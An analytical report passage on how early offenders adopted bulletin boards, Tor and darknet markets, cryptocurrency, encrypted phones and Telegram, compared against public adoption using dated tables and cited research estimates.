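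Offenders on the boards only partly fit the expectation of a small circle of capable hobbyists with few followers. The phone phreaks fit it, although anyone who could read a message could use the codes they posted. The child exploitation offenders fit it poorly. Hartman said a user needed only a rudimentary knowledge of the equipment, which the owner's manual supplied. These offenders joined early because they badly wanted to meet others like themselves in secret, and the online services had already done the difficult technical work.

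### The five dates

| Date | Best estimate | Source | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public availability | February 1978 | Histories of the first board; a witness in the October record of the Senate Judiciary Committee also gives 1978 | Firm |
| First documented criminal use | 1980 for phone fraud, 1984 for card data | Sterling for 8BBS; the TRW incident | Fair, and earlier cases are likely |
| Routine criminal use | By 1985 | Soma and colleagues, on boards that shared phone codes | Firm as a latest date, but it may have begun years earlier |
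| Mass public use | 1994 at the earliest | An estimate by the magazine *InfoWorld* of 17 million US users | Weak, since callers used several boards and 17 million was under 7 percent of the population |
| Mainstream harm | After 1998, on the web | CyberTipline reports of child exploitation | Firm that it happened, loose on when |

Going by these dates, phone fraud was routine on the boards at least nine years before anything that could count as mass public use. Phone fraudsters therefore look like early adopters, though many were teenage computer hobbyists who would have used the boards early whether or not they broke the law. The warning period for child exploitation was at least 13 years, from the 1985 hearings to the opening of the CyberTipline. There was hardly any warning for stolen phone codes, because the crime was already common by the time lawyers and legislators were writing about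 it.

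## Tor and darknet markets

Tor is free software that conceals who is communicating with whom on the internet. A user's computer normally picks three relays, which are servers run by volunteers around the world, and wraps each message in three layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the message next. The first relay can identify the user and the last can identify the site they want, but neither can identify both. The method is called onion routing because of these layers.

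People use Tor in two ways. Some browse the ordinary web, perhaps to read a newspaper their government blocks, and the newspaper's server receives the last relay's address instead of the reader's. Others visit hidden services, which are websites that also hide their own location. The visitor and the site each build a chain of relays to a meeting point, which hides each one's address from the other. Only people running Tor can open these sites, which include the darknet markets.

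### From the navy to Silk Road

Offenders had no part in inventing Tor or its hidden services. David Goldschlag, Michael Reed and Paul Syverson started work on onion routing at the US Naval Research Laboratory in 1995, according to the Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains the software. Roger Dingledine, a recent graduate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later joined Syverson and named the new version Tor. On 20 September 2002, Dingledine told a mailing list that the network was "functional and deployed", though "just for show for now" (Dingledine, 2002, *pre-alpha*). The network had about a dozen relays at the end of 2003. On 8 April 2004, Dingledine announced working hidden services and asked readers to report bugs (Dingledine, 2004, *Rendezvous points are implemented*).

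The earliest well-attested criminal use of Tor dates from 2006. That September, prosecutors in Konstanz, Germany, seized six Tor servers while investigating child abuse images, according to *TOR servers seized in Germany* (2006), a report by the European digital rights group EDRi. Investigators had apparently found the servers' addresses in a chat room where people traded the images. The servers were probably exit relays, the last servers that Tor traffic passes through, so the offenders were using the ordinary internet through Tor and the servers' owners were bystanders. Other offenders may have done the same years earlier without being detected, since Tor is designed to conceal its users' activity.

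By July 2008, Eric Marques of Dublin had set up a hosting service for criminal hidden sites. The US Department of Justice's *Dark Web Child Pornography Facilitator Sentenced to 27 Years in Prison* describes the service as free. The Record's *Freedom Hosting admin gets 27 years in prison for hosting child pornography* reports that the service, called Freedom Hosting, held more than 200 child exploitation sites. It let people publish such material without knowing how to run a hidden server, much as booter services let customers order attacks without knowing how to carry them out.

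Drug sellers came to Tor later. The Farmer's Market was operating on the ordinary internet by 2006, under the name Adamflowers, and moved to Tor in 2010. Silk Road opened in February 2011, and US authorities closed it and arrested its operator in October 2013. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) describes such markets as platforms for managing risk, because the site sells no drugs. Buyer and seller never meet, the site holds payments in escrow, and reviews expose sellers who cheat.

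### Why drug markets came late

Tor's hidden services had worked for almost seven years by the time Silk Road opened. The usual explanation for the delay is that buyers had no anonymous way to pay. Card payments and bank transfers identify the payer, and the companies that process them can refuse. Bitcoin, a digital currency that needs no bank, appeared in January 2009. Silk Road opened 25 months later and accepted only bitcoin.

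A drug market could operate on Tor without bitcoin, as The Farmer's Market did. According to the US Department of Justice's *Creators and Operators of On-line Narcotics Marketplace on the TOR Network Arrested* (2012), it took PayPal, Western Union, cash and two lesser-known online payment systems, and it supplied about 3,000 customers in 34 countries. But it stayed small. From January 2007 to October 2009, its operators processed 5,256 orders worth $1.04 million, or about $31,000 a month. Those sales predate the move to Tor, but later sales were not much larger. About $2.5 million had passed through the site by 2012, which implies roughly $50,000 a month after October 2009. In *Traveling the Silk Road*, Christin (2012) estimated Silk Road's sales in 2012 at $1.22 million a month, about 24 times as much.

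The Farmer's Market also had to pay intermediaries to collect customers' money and forward it to bank accounts in places such as Panama and Budapest. Bitcoin made these intermediaries unnecessary, which probably explains part of the difference in size.

Child abuse sites, where people could swap images without paying, had a host on Tor before bitcoin existed. That fits the payment explanation, but other differences could also explain it. These offenders had an unusually strong reason to hide, and unlike drug dealers, they had nothing to mail.

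Tor was also becoming easier to use, and Christin credits this as well as bitcoin. Dingledine's 2002 message listed nine steps for getting started, most of them commands to type. Work on Tor Browser, which packages the software as an ordinary web browser, began in 2008. The browser and bitcoin arrived too close together for the dates to show which mattered more. Most likely, a small drug market could survive on Tor without bitcoin, but a large one needed both a payment method that no company could block and software that ordinary buyers could use.

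A crime may therefore become practical only once a second technology supplies what the first lacks. Someone who warned in 2004 that hidden services would lead to large online drug markets would have seemed wrong until 2011. A better forecast would have listed what such a market required. The post could already deliver small parcels, and eBay had shown that reviews could make strangers trust each other, so the forecaster should have watched for a way to pay. Silk Road appeared only two years after one existed. This list is easy to write in hindsight, though, and an analyst in 2004 might just as reasonably have thought that the obstacle was the small number of people using Tor.

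### Counting the sales

Silk Road required customers to leave reviews, which gave researchers an unusually good view of an illegal trade. Christin's software visited the site almost daily from February to July 2012 and recorded 24,385 items. He used the reviews as a stand-in for sales and combined them with the advertised prices.

Soska and Christin extended the method to 35 markets between 2013 and 2015, and analysed 16 of them. They counted each review as one unit sold, even though some customers bought several, so true sales were probably higher. A seller who wanted to pause sales without losing an item's reviews might raise its price to millions of dollars, so the researchers removed prices above $10,000, then any that were more than five times the item's median or less than a quarter of it.

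The markets were often offline, so the researchers also had to estimate how many reviews their software had missed. They borrowed a method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake. If one visit records M reviews, and a later visit records n reviews from the same period, of which m were also in the first batch, the estimated total is:

F = nM / m

With 400 reviews collected on the first visit, 500 on the second and 200 on both, the estimated total is 1,000. On Agora, a large but unreliable market, a single visit typically captured fewer than half the reviews. After ten or more visits, coverage of the large markets approached 90 percent.

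By 2013 Silk Road was selling about $300,000 worth of goods a day, roughly seven times its 2012 rate. When it closed, its buyers and sellers moved to rival sites, and by late January 2014 total sales were far higher than before the closure. Most sellers took in less than $10,000 over the whole period studied by Soska and Christin, who conclude that the markets mainly compete with street dealers rather than with the organisations that move drugs in bulk.

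### Sites, visits and users

Estimates of how much of Tor is criminal vary widely because researchers have counted different things. In *Cryptopolitik and the Darknet*, Moore and Rid (2016) counted sites. They crawled hidden services and judged 1,547 of the 2,723 sites they could classify, or 57 percent, to be illicit. They could not classify another 2,482 sites, mostly because they were empty. Including those sites in the total lowers the illicit share to 30 percent.

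*Empirical analysis of Tor hidden services* (2016) used a large number of Tor servers to record requests to hidden services over six months. It observed about 80,000 hidden services, of which around 45,000 were online at any one time. Child abuse sites and servers that control botnets received the most requests. These counts don't measure the number of criminal users, because infected computers contact botnet servers automatically, and police and researchers also visit abuse sites.

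*The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately in free countries* (Jardine, Lindner and Owenson, 2020) used data from entry relays, the first link in each user's chain of relays, and estimated that about 6.7 percent of Tor users connect to hidden services on an average day in an average country. The share was 7.8 percent in countries that Freedom House classes as politically free and 4.8 percent in those it classes as not free. This may be because people under repressive governments have more need of Tor to reach ordinary sites.

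The 6.7 percent figure is only a rough proxy for criminal use. Some hidden services are lawful, including sites for whistleblowers, and a fraudster can use Tor on the ordinary web without opening a hidden service. Averaging across countries also gives a small country as much weight as a large one.

An invented example shows how the three measures can differ. On one day, 10,000 computers use Tor, and 670 of them connect to hidden services. Of those, 70 are infected machines that contact a botnet's server every five minutes, making 20,160 requests. The other 600 belong to people who each open three sites, making 1,800 requests. The botnet then accounts for 92 percent of requests to hidden services, but only 0.7 percent of Tor users and a single site. If most of the other sites are small drug shops with hardly any customers, the share of sites that are illicit will also be high.

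Lawfare, a US national security website, put the number of Tor users at just under 2 million a day. If 6.7 percent of them visit hidden services, that is about 130,000 people a day.

### How large the trade became

In June 2025 European police shut down Archetyp, a drug market with 612,000 registered users that had run for five years. Europol put its total sales at €250 million or more, or about €50 million a year. Europol and the EU's drugs agency had estimated that people in the EU spent at least €31 billion on illegal drugs in 2021. Even if every Archetyp customer lived in the EU, its yearly sales would have been less than 0.2 percent of that amount.

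Archetyp had competitors, but darknet markets together probably account for no more than a few percent of the world's drug trade. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted about $2 billion in bitcoin flowing to darknet markets worldwide in 2024. Americans alone spent nearly $150 billion on four major drugs in 2016, according to the RAND Corporation. The comparison is crude because the $2 billion includes some goods other than drugs and excludes Monero, the more private currency that Archetyp used.

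Russia is the main exception. Hydra, a Russian-language market, had couriers hide packets around cities for buyers to collect, so it did not depend on the post. German police seized its servers in 2022 and reported about 17 million customer accounts and sales of at least €1.23 billion in 2020. Even allowing for people with several accounts, Hydra's customers were no longer only enthusiasts.

Dark web discussion topics have changed little in recent years. *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web* (Ricaldi, Allodi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 25,065 sites between January 2020 and January 2026 and sorted their content into 55 topics. About 75 percent of the discussion belonged to a small core of persistent topics, and about 3 percent to short-lived ones. The median topic lasted 75 months, about the length of the study, so many topics may have lasted much longer. The method favours continuity, however,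 because the study excluded sites with fewer than five snapshots and did not cover messaging apps.

Ricaldi and colleagues note that cybercriminals also use Telegram to recruit, coordinate and leak stolen data. Drug dealers take local orders through messaging apps, which suits buyers who want same-day delivery and don't want to learn about Tor or bitcoin. Nobody has measured the shift to messaging apps as well as Soska and Christin measured the darknet markets, because private chats leave no public reviews to count.

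The largest known illicit market also operated without Tor, so an analyst who watched only Tor would have missed it. Huione Guarantee, a Chinese-language marketplace that served money launderers and online scammers, ran on Telegram until the app banned it in May 2025. Elliptic, another company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated the market's transactions at at least $27 billion.

### The five dates

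Offenders' need for secrecy gave them a reason to adopt Tor early. People who shared child abuse images did so, and had a hosting service on it by 2008, but drug dealers did not start using it until 2010 or 2011. The researchers and privacy activists who built the network used it before either group, and the general public has never adopted it in large numbers.

| Date | Best estimate | Source | How firm |
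|---|---|---|---|
| Public availability | September 2002 for Tor, April 2004 for hidden services | Dingledine's announcements | Firm |
| First documented criminal use | 2006 for child abuse images, 2010 for a drug market | EDRi on the German seizures; histories of The Farmer's Market | Fair, and earlier cases are likely |
| Routine criminal use | July 2008 for child abuse images, 2011 for drugs | US Department of Justice on the hosting service; Soska and Christin on Silk Road | Firm for the services' opening dates, less so for how soon many offenders used them |
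| Mass public use | Not reached; daily users peaked at 7 million, about 0.1 percent of people online | Ricaldi and colleagues, citing the Tor Project's statistics | Firm that it has not happened |
| Mainstream harm | By 2020 for drugs in Russia, not clearly reached elsewhere | German police figures for Hydra | Fair, since accounts outnumber customers |

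## Cryptocurrency

Bitcoin, the first successful cryptocurrency, needs no bank because a network of computers keeps a public record, called the blockchain, of every payment. Payments go between addresses, which are strings of letters and digits that anyone can create without giving a name. Anyone can trace payments from one address to the next, but finding out who controls an address takes investigation.

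### E-gold and Liberty Reserve

Criminals used digital money for years before bitcoin existed. Douglas Jackson, a Florida doctor, co-founded e-gold in 1996. It let people pay each other online in claims on stored gold. Opening an account took little more than an email address, and nobody could reverse a payment. Both features suited the card fraudsters on forums such as Shadowcrew. In 2008 Jackson pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money.

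Liberty Reserve grew out of the trade in e-gold. *Liberty Reserve et al. Indictment* (2013) alleges that its founders had run a service that exchanged ordinary money for e-gold, "then the most popular digital currency in operation". The US Department of Justice (2013) alleged that their own currency attracted more than a million users and laundered over $6 billion from crimes such as card fraud, hacking and drug dealing. Courthouse News reported that some customers made little effort to appear legitimate, using account names such as "Russia Hackers".

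The US Department of Justice also called virtually all of Liberty Reserve's 55 million transactions illegal, a claim it never had to prove. According to the department's *Founder of Liberty Reserve Pleads Guilty to Laundering More Than $250 Million*, Arthur Budovsky admitted to laundering more than $250 million, about 4 percent of the alleged $6 billion.

Liberty Reserve was still growing when bitcoin appeared, and for several years it mattered far more to criminals. Prosecutors put its turnover at $1.4 billion a year, nearly 100 times Silk Road's estimated sales in 2012. Even if only a tenth of that turnover was criminal, Liberty Reserve would still have handled about ten times as much criminal money as Silk Road. Most cybercriminals apparently stayed with a service they knew, while online drug dealers adopted bitcoin. In May 2013 US authorities closed Liberty Reserve and arrested Budovsky,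 which gave its customers a reason to prefer bitcoin, since it had no owner who could be arrested.

### From drug payments to ransomware

Bitcoin's first users were mostly hobbyists. In June 2010 a member of the main bitcoin forum started a thread about how an online heroin store might use the currency. Silk Road opened eight months later, after its founder had advertised it in the same thread.

Extortion came next, through ransomware, which is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can sell the key. In the first known case, in 1989, the attacker distributed the malware on floppy disks and told victims to mail $189 to a post office box in Panama. Later attackers took payment through e-gold, Liberty Reserve or prepaid vouchers, which people bought with cash in shops. But a company could freeze an account or cancel a voucher, and a gang with thousands of voucher codes had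 to sell them at a discount to someone who could cash them.

CryptoLocker appeared in September 2013 and gave victims about 72 hours to pay roughly $300 in vouchers or bitcoin. According to American investigators, it infected more than 234,000 computers. They cited an estimate that victims paid $27 million in ransoms in the first two months, but researchers who later recovered the victims' keys thought the gang had made only about $3 million in all. Either sum was enough to attract imitators. In May 2015 a website called Tox began offering a free kit for making ransomware in return for a share of the ransoms, so an extortionist no longer needed to write any code.

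Bitcoin removed the limit that $500 vouchers had placed on the size of ransoms. A gang could give each victim a separate address, watch the payment arrive and hand over the decryption key, and no company could intervene. In February 2016, Hollywood Presbyterian, a Los Angeles hospital, paid about $17,000 in bitcoin to get its systems back. In 2024, Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States, paid $22 million, the equivalent of 44,000 vouchers.

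Ransomware existed before cryptocurrency, but gangs probably could not have collected ransoms in the millions without it. Bitcoin alone does not explain ransomware's growth, because gangs also needed sound encryption, ways into company networks and partners to share the work. Ransom payments are also a poor measure of the harm. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England but brought in well under $1 million worldwide. Ireland's health service paid no ransom when it was attacked in 2021, but it lost access to most of its computer systems.

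### How much of it is criminal

Estimates of the illicit share range from almost half to less than 1 percent. Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019) give the highest estimate in *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*. They studied the bitcoin blockchain from its first block on 3 January 2009 to April 2017. They first grouped addresses into users. If one payment draws on addresses A and B, and another draws on B and C, the same person presumably controls all three.

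They then took users whose coins the police had seized, or who had dealt with known darknet markets, and looked for similar users in two ways. First, they searched for communities of users who traded mainly with each other. Second, they looked at behaviour, such as attempts to hide the origin of coins or a burst of payments after a darknet market closed, and adjusted for the police not catching offenders at random. The two methods gave similar results. On average, 26 percent of users were mainly engaged in illegal activity, and they accounted for 46 percent of transactions and 23 percent of the dollar value.

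In *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, Makarov and Schoar (2021) identified the addresses of 1,043 entities, including exchanges, gambling sites, darknet markets and ransomware attackers. They found that 90 percent of the volume on the blockchain was spurious, because people constantly move coins between their own addresses. Of the rest, about three quarters had involved exchanges and other trading businesses since 2015. Illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3 percent.

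Foley and colleagues' figure of 46 percent is a share of transactions, while Makarov and Schoar's 3 percent is a share of value. Measured by value, Foley and colleagues' estimate is half as large. Makarov and Schoar give two reasons for the remaining gap. Foley and colleagues excluded exchanges because they wanted to study payments for goods and services, and this removed most lawful activity from the total. Their method could also count the same money several times by mistaking the short-lived addresses that criminals use to hide a trail for separate illegal users.

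An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Of $1,000 in real payments, $750 involves exchanges, $25 is criminal and $225 is neither. The criminal share is 2.5 percent, or 10 percent if a researcher excludes the exchange payments. If the criminals then pass their $25 through three more addresses, and the researcher counts each transfer as another illegal payment, the illegal total becomes $100 out of $325, or 31 percent, with exchanges still excluded.

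But Makarov and Schoar's figure is too low, because they could count only the criminals they had identified. They found about $16 million in ransom payments in 2020. US financial firms' reports to the Treasury that year listed $416 million in suspected ransomware payments. The true share of value probably lies between the two estimates, and for 2020 it was probably much nearer the lower one.

Companies that trace cryptocurrency for banks and police forces also count only what they can identify, though they cover many currencies besides bitcoin. Their latest totals are records:

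| Company | Illicit total for 2025 | Share of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | At least $154 billion | Under 1% |
| TRM Labs | $158 billion | 1.2% |

The first total comes from Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026), and the share comes from The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain* (2026). The second row comes from TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026).

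Much of the increase comes from sanctions. TRM Labs counted $93 billion going to sanctioned entities and jurisdictions, including $72 billion in a single token tied to the Russian rouble. It acknowledged that not all of the token's use was sanctions evasion, and that new sanctions and better tracing had raised the count. Without the sanctioned payments, TRM's total would be $65 billion. New sanctions can raise the total even if nobody changes their behaviour, because payments to a recipient can become illicit when a government blacklists it.

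The companies also revise their figures heavily. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the estimate for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion. The illicit share also depends on the total volume used to calculate it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* (2026) quoted an earlier version of TRM's work that gave 1.5 percent for the same $158 billion, so TRM's total must have grown from about $10.5 trillion to $13.2 trillion between versions. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between years or companies therefore mean little.

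Foley and colleagues found that strong growth in illegal bitcoin activity came three or four years before strong growth in legal activity. For much of the period, illegal users made 60 to 80 percent of transactions. The number of legal users then rose by about 250 percent between the start of 2016 and April 2017, while the number of illegal users rose by almost 30 percent. The researchers concluded that illegal users seemed to be "relatively early adopters of bitcoin as a payment system".

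Drug buyers were probably among the first people to spend bitcoin regularly, but speculators and hobbyists owned it before them. A study of payments captures few of the lawful users who bought bitcoin on an exchange and held it in the hope of a profit. When Christin measured Silk Road in 2012, its sales were equivalent to only 4.5 to 9 percent of the trading on bitcoin exchanges.

### Offenders who preferred cash

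A high criminal share among early users also does not show how many criminals used bitcoin. *Money talks* (Kruisbergen, Leukfeldt and colleagues, 2019) examined how organised crime offenders in the Netherlands handled their profits, using 30 large police investigations chosen to range from offline drug smuggling to cybercrime. Cryptocurrency appeared only in the cases that involved information technology. Even in those cases, online drug dealers and offenders who used malware or phishing turned at least part of their digital money into cash.

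Cash is attractive to criminals because shops accept it, its value does not halve in a few months, and it leaves no public record. Thirty investigations cannot show how common cryptocurrency was among all Dutch criminals, and the police may have been better at finding banknotes than bitcoins. Still, the offenders in these cases were serious and had a lot of money to hide, and the traditional criminals among them had apparently ignored bitcoin for years after its launch.

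Laundering has changed since then. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis' estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, with Chinese-language networks handling $16.1 billion of it. These networks sell laundering as a service, so clients do not need to understand cryptocurrency. However, the estimate covers money that was already digital, and a street dealer paid in cash may still have little use for cryptocurrency.

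### What an observer in 2011 could have foreseen

Drug payments were easy to see because Silk Road was open to anyone with Tor, and journalists were writing about it by June 2011. A harder test of early criminal use as a leading indicator is whether an observer could have foreseen the other crimes that later did so much damage.

An observer could have predicted ransomware paid in bitcoin from earlier cryptography research and extortionists' existing payment methods, though not from watching Silk Road. In 1992 the cryptographers Sebastiaan von Solms and David Naccache explained how a kidnapper could use anonymous electronic cash to collect a ransom safely. In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung described how malware could encrypt a victim's files so that only the attacker held the key. Extortionists were already using vouchers and Liberty Reserve before they adopted bitcoin. The first famous attempt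 at extortion with bitcoin came in 2012, when a man falsely claimed to have stolen Mitt Romney's tax returns and demanded $1 million.

An FBI intelligence assessment from April 2012, which later leaked, reasonably expected cybercriminals to use bitcoin as one more way to pay, alongside established currencies such as WebMoney. It also discussed money laundering and the theft of coins from users and exchanges. The bureau was right that most criminals would not switch to bitcoin at once.

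An early sign of cryptocurrency investment fraud appeared in November 2011, when Trendon Shavers, a Texan, began advertising an investment on the bitcoin forum that promised up to 7 percent interest a week. It was a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid earlier investors with later investors' money. His victims were bitcoin enthusiasts, because few other people owned bitcoin. Fraud against the general public became practical only when people could buy cryptocurrency with a phone app or at a machine in a shop. Scammers then persuaded people who had never owned any to buy it and send it to fake trading sites. In 2024 Americans reported losing $5.8 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud, according to the FBI. An observer in 2011 could have predicted this fraud, because the method was old, but not when ordinary people would become able to pay in cryptocurrency.

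Thefts had also begun by June 2011, when a forum member reported losing 25,000 bitcoins, then worth about $500,000. Within days, an intruder broke into Mt. Gox, the largest exchange. Nobody could have predicted the scale of later cases from these, since all the bitcoins in existence were worth less than $50 million at the end of 2011.

On 29 October 2026 thieves took more than 100 times that sum from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) reports that money began leaving Binance's hot wallets, the accounts an exchange keeps online for everyday withdrawals, at around 4:20 p.m. Eastern Time. Within the first hour, the attackers submitted validly signed authorisations on the Ethereum network that let their own code run in a Binance wallet, and they used that code to empty the wallet.

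Billions of dollars of the haul were in stablecoins, whose issuers try to keep each coin worth a dollar and can freeze stolen coins. The attackers therefore hurried to swap them, and in nearly 20 minutes exchanged $325 million in stablecoins for $285 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, giving up about 12 percent of the value for coins that nobody could freeze. The first freezes came at 5:14 p.m., less than an hour after the theft began.

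Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the Secret Service blamed the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and put the loss at more than $6.3 billion. About $3 billion had been frozen by 2 November. The thieves, or launderers working for them, spread the rest through some 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. The FBI had already blamed the group for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Greig also cites Chainalysis' estimate that suspected North Korean thefts have exceeded $13 billion since 2021.

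Someone in 2011 might have predicted that cryptocurrency exchanges would attract thieves as banks do. But the drug listings on Silk Road gave no indication that a government would become the most successful thief. Predicting that would have required thinking about which states were short of foreign currency and had capable hackers.

### The five dates

Offenders adopted bitcoin in the order their needs would suggest, starting with online drug dealers, followed by extortionists and finally fraudsters who target the general public.

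| Date | Best estimate | Source | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public availability | January 2009 | Foley and colleagues on the first block | Firm |
| First documented criminal use | February 2011 | Soska and Christin on Silk Road's opening | Firm as a latest date for drug sales |
| Routine criminal use | 2011 for drugs, 2015 for extortion | Soska and Christin; the security company McAfee on the Tox kit | Fair, since practised gangs used ransomware earlier |
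| Mass public use | 2021 | A Pew Research Center survey in which 16 percent of US adults had ever used or invested in cryptocurrency | Fair for the United States, loose elsewhere |
| Mainstream harm | 2017 for ransomware, 2021 for investment fraud | Britain's National Audit Office on WannaCry; US Federal Trade Commission fraud reports | Firm that it happened, loose on when |

Drug sales with cryptocurrency were routine about ten years before mass public use, which supports the premise that some offenders adopt early. The warning for ransomware was much shorter. CryptoLocker appeared 44 months before WannaCry, and the Tox kit only 24 months before.

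## Encrypted phones and messaging apps

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A few offenders installed encryption software on their own computers in the 1990s, some later paid for phones designed to resist police access, and many now use ordinary apps that encrypt messages by default. All three can provide end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company that carries the message cannot read it.

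### Pretty Good Privacy

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear activist in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, as free software. Each PGP user has a public key and a mathematically related private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which the user keeps, can decrypt it. Strangers can therefore write to each other in secret without first sharing a secret key.

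The earliest known criminal user of PGP was William Steen, a Californian who traded in child abuse images and then tried to hire someone to kill a witness. Dexheimer (1993) reported in the Denver Westword article *A Cure for the Common Code* that Steen had begun a 68-month sentence that August. Police experts found that he had protected his computer diary with PGP, but they could not read the diary, which they thought might name other victims. Steen must have adopted PGP within about two years of its release. Many law-abiding people also adopted it in that period, including more than 500 law enforcement officers by one police trainer's estimate.

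Cases like Steen's led to bold forecasts. In Bulkeley's *Cipher Probe* (1994), a computer crime specialist predicted that criminals would routinely encrypt their information within two years. The Clinton administration was then promoting the Clipper chip, an encryption device to which government agencies would hold the keys. Denning's *Crime and Crypto on the Information Superhighway* (1995) warned that if the public rejected such schemes, wiretaps and seized records could become "tools of the past". The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* quotes FBI director Louis Freeh as saying that widespread strong encryption would "devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism".

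In *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Denning and Baugh (1997) reported on a survey of investigators, most of whom had not yet seen large organised crime groups make much use of encryption. Encryption took effort, and the groups already felt fairly safe. Most of the paedophiles and hackers caught using encryption had the skill to install PGP. The FBI estimated that it met encryption in 5 to 6 percent of 2,000 computer forensics cases in 1996. In most of the cases that Denning and Baugh heard about, investigators got the key from the suspect, found it on a disk, guessed the password or relied on other evidence. The survey went out through mailing lists and personal contacts, so it gives only a rough picture.

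### Phones for criminals

Vincent Ramos and two partners founded Phantom Secure in Canada in 2008, according to UNODC's *United States of America v. Ramos*. The company sold modified BlackBerry phones that exchanged encrypted messages over its own network. A relative of Ramos told Vice that it began as a legitimate privacy business and only later knowingly served criminals. The US Department of Justice found that new customers needed a reference from an existing one, and that the company remotely erased phones the police had seized. FBI staff infiltrated the company and recorded Ramos, according to *Going dark?* (Hartel and van Wegberg, 2021). In May 2019 he received a nine-year sentence. The US Department of Justice said he was the first head of such a company to be convicted in the United States.

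French police began investigating EncroChat in 2017 because they kept finding its phones on organised crime suspects. Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) puts the price at about €1,000 for a phone and €1,500 for six months' service, or €4,000 for the first year. The service ran through servers in France, and investigators eventually installed a technical device that gave them access to the messages. Investigators read many of the messages in real time, according to Eurojust and Europol (2020), which announced the operation that July.

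Eurojust reported that many EncroChat customers then moved to a rival, Sky ECC. Belgian police were already investigating Sky ECC after finding it on phones they had seized. From mid-February 2021, the authorities could monitor about 70,000 of its users, and in March they carried out mass raids.

Some Sky ECC customers moved to ANOM, which the FBI secretly ran. American University's *Operation Trojan Shield* explains that the bureau had recruited an informant from Phantom Secure and used them to front a new company. Corder, Perry and Spagat date ANOM's launch to October 2019. Customers paid about $1,700 for six months' service, and the FBI received a copy of every message. Security Magazine's *US and Australian law enforcement hack into app* reports that the police had planned for Sky ECC's customers to move to ANOM.

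Times of San Diego's *CEO Sentenced to 9 Years for Providing Encrypted Cell Phones* (2019) gives the number of Phantom Secure phones. The Record's *Belgian and Dutch police take down encrypted criminal chat platform Sky ECC* (2021) reports the first Sky ECC arrests.

| Service | Size | Arrests | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Secure | At least 7,000 phones in use when police arrested Ramos in 2018 | Ramos; no overall count of customers | Times of San Diego |
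| EncroChat | More than 60,000 users | 6,558 by June 2023 | Eurojust |
| Sky ECC | About 170,000 users | More than 100 at the shutdown, and more later | Eurojust; The Record |
| ANOM | About 12,000 phones | More than 500 in two days in June 2021, at least 800 in all | US Department of Justice; Courthouse News |

The networks that police have broken into since then were smaller. Exclu, which police closed in 2023, had about 3,000 users. Ghost, which they closed in September 2024, had several thousand, and Matrix, which they closed that December, had at least 8,000 accounts. Customers may have scattered among small services or switched to free apps, but nobody has counted them.

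### Early adopters or niche customers?

Phantom Secure's criminal customers were ahead of the public. WhatsApp did not offer end-to-end encryption to all of its more than one billion users until April 2016, eight years after Phantom Secure opened. But encrypted phone companies had few customers. Even Sky ECC had only about one user for every 6,000 people on WhatsApp. Slightly more than a fifth of Sky ECC's users were in Belgium and the Netherlands, where the trade was unusually strong, yet they made up only about 0.1 percent of the two countries' population.

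Most offenders apparently got encryption when everyone else did, often without looking for it. Hartel and van Wegberg searched Dutch criminal judgments from 2015 to 2020 and found 2,390 that involved WhatsApp and 439 that involved PGP phones, their term for phones like those sold by EncroChat. Dutch courts mainly publish judgments in serious cases, so the true proportion of PGP phones was probably even lower. In the samples the researchers examined closely, 53 percent of the PGP cases were mainly about drugs, compared with 9 percent of the WhatsApp cases. They suggest that an offender might use WhatsApp with customers or victims and a PGP phone with accomplices.

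The phone trade was therefore a niche beside the mass market for messaging apps. A trafficker might reasonably pay at least €3,000 a year for a phone that someone else could wipe, but a street dealer needed an app that customers already had. In 1997, Denning and Baugh considered what software companies were likely to build and predicted that many criminals would use whatever encryption came with popular products, because installing anything extra took more effort. An analyst who watched only the specialist phone sellers would have learned a lot about drug trafficking, but not when ordinary offenders would start to encrypt their messages.

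### Telegram

Telegram, a messaging app launched in 2013, is less private than many of its users suppose. It encrypts ordinary chats between each device and its own servers, but the company holds the keys and can read them. Only "secret chats" between two people are end-to-end encrypted, and users have to turn them on. Group chats and public channels are not end-to-end encrypted.

Islamic State turned to Telegram in 2015, after Twitter had closed many of its supporters' accounts. In September of that year, Telegram introduced channels, which let one account broadcast to any number of followers. Islamic State was using them within weeks, and in November it claimed responsibility for the Paris attacks on Telegram. Days later, Telegram said it had blocked 78 channels linked to the group. Islamic State members also used private messages on Telegram to guide attackers, including some who killed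 people in France in 2016. The group adopted channels quickly, but it was not an early adopter of Telegram itself, which had about 100 million monthly users by February 2016.

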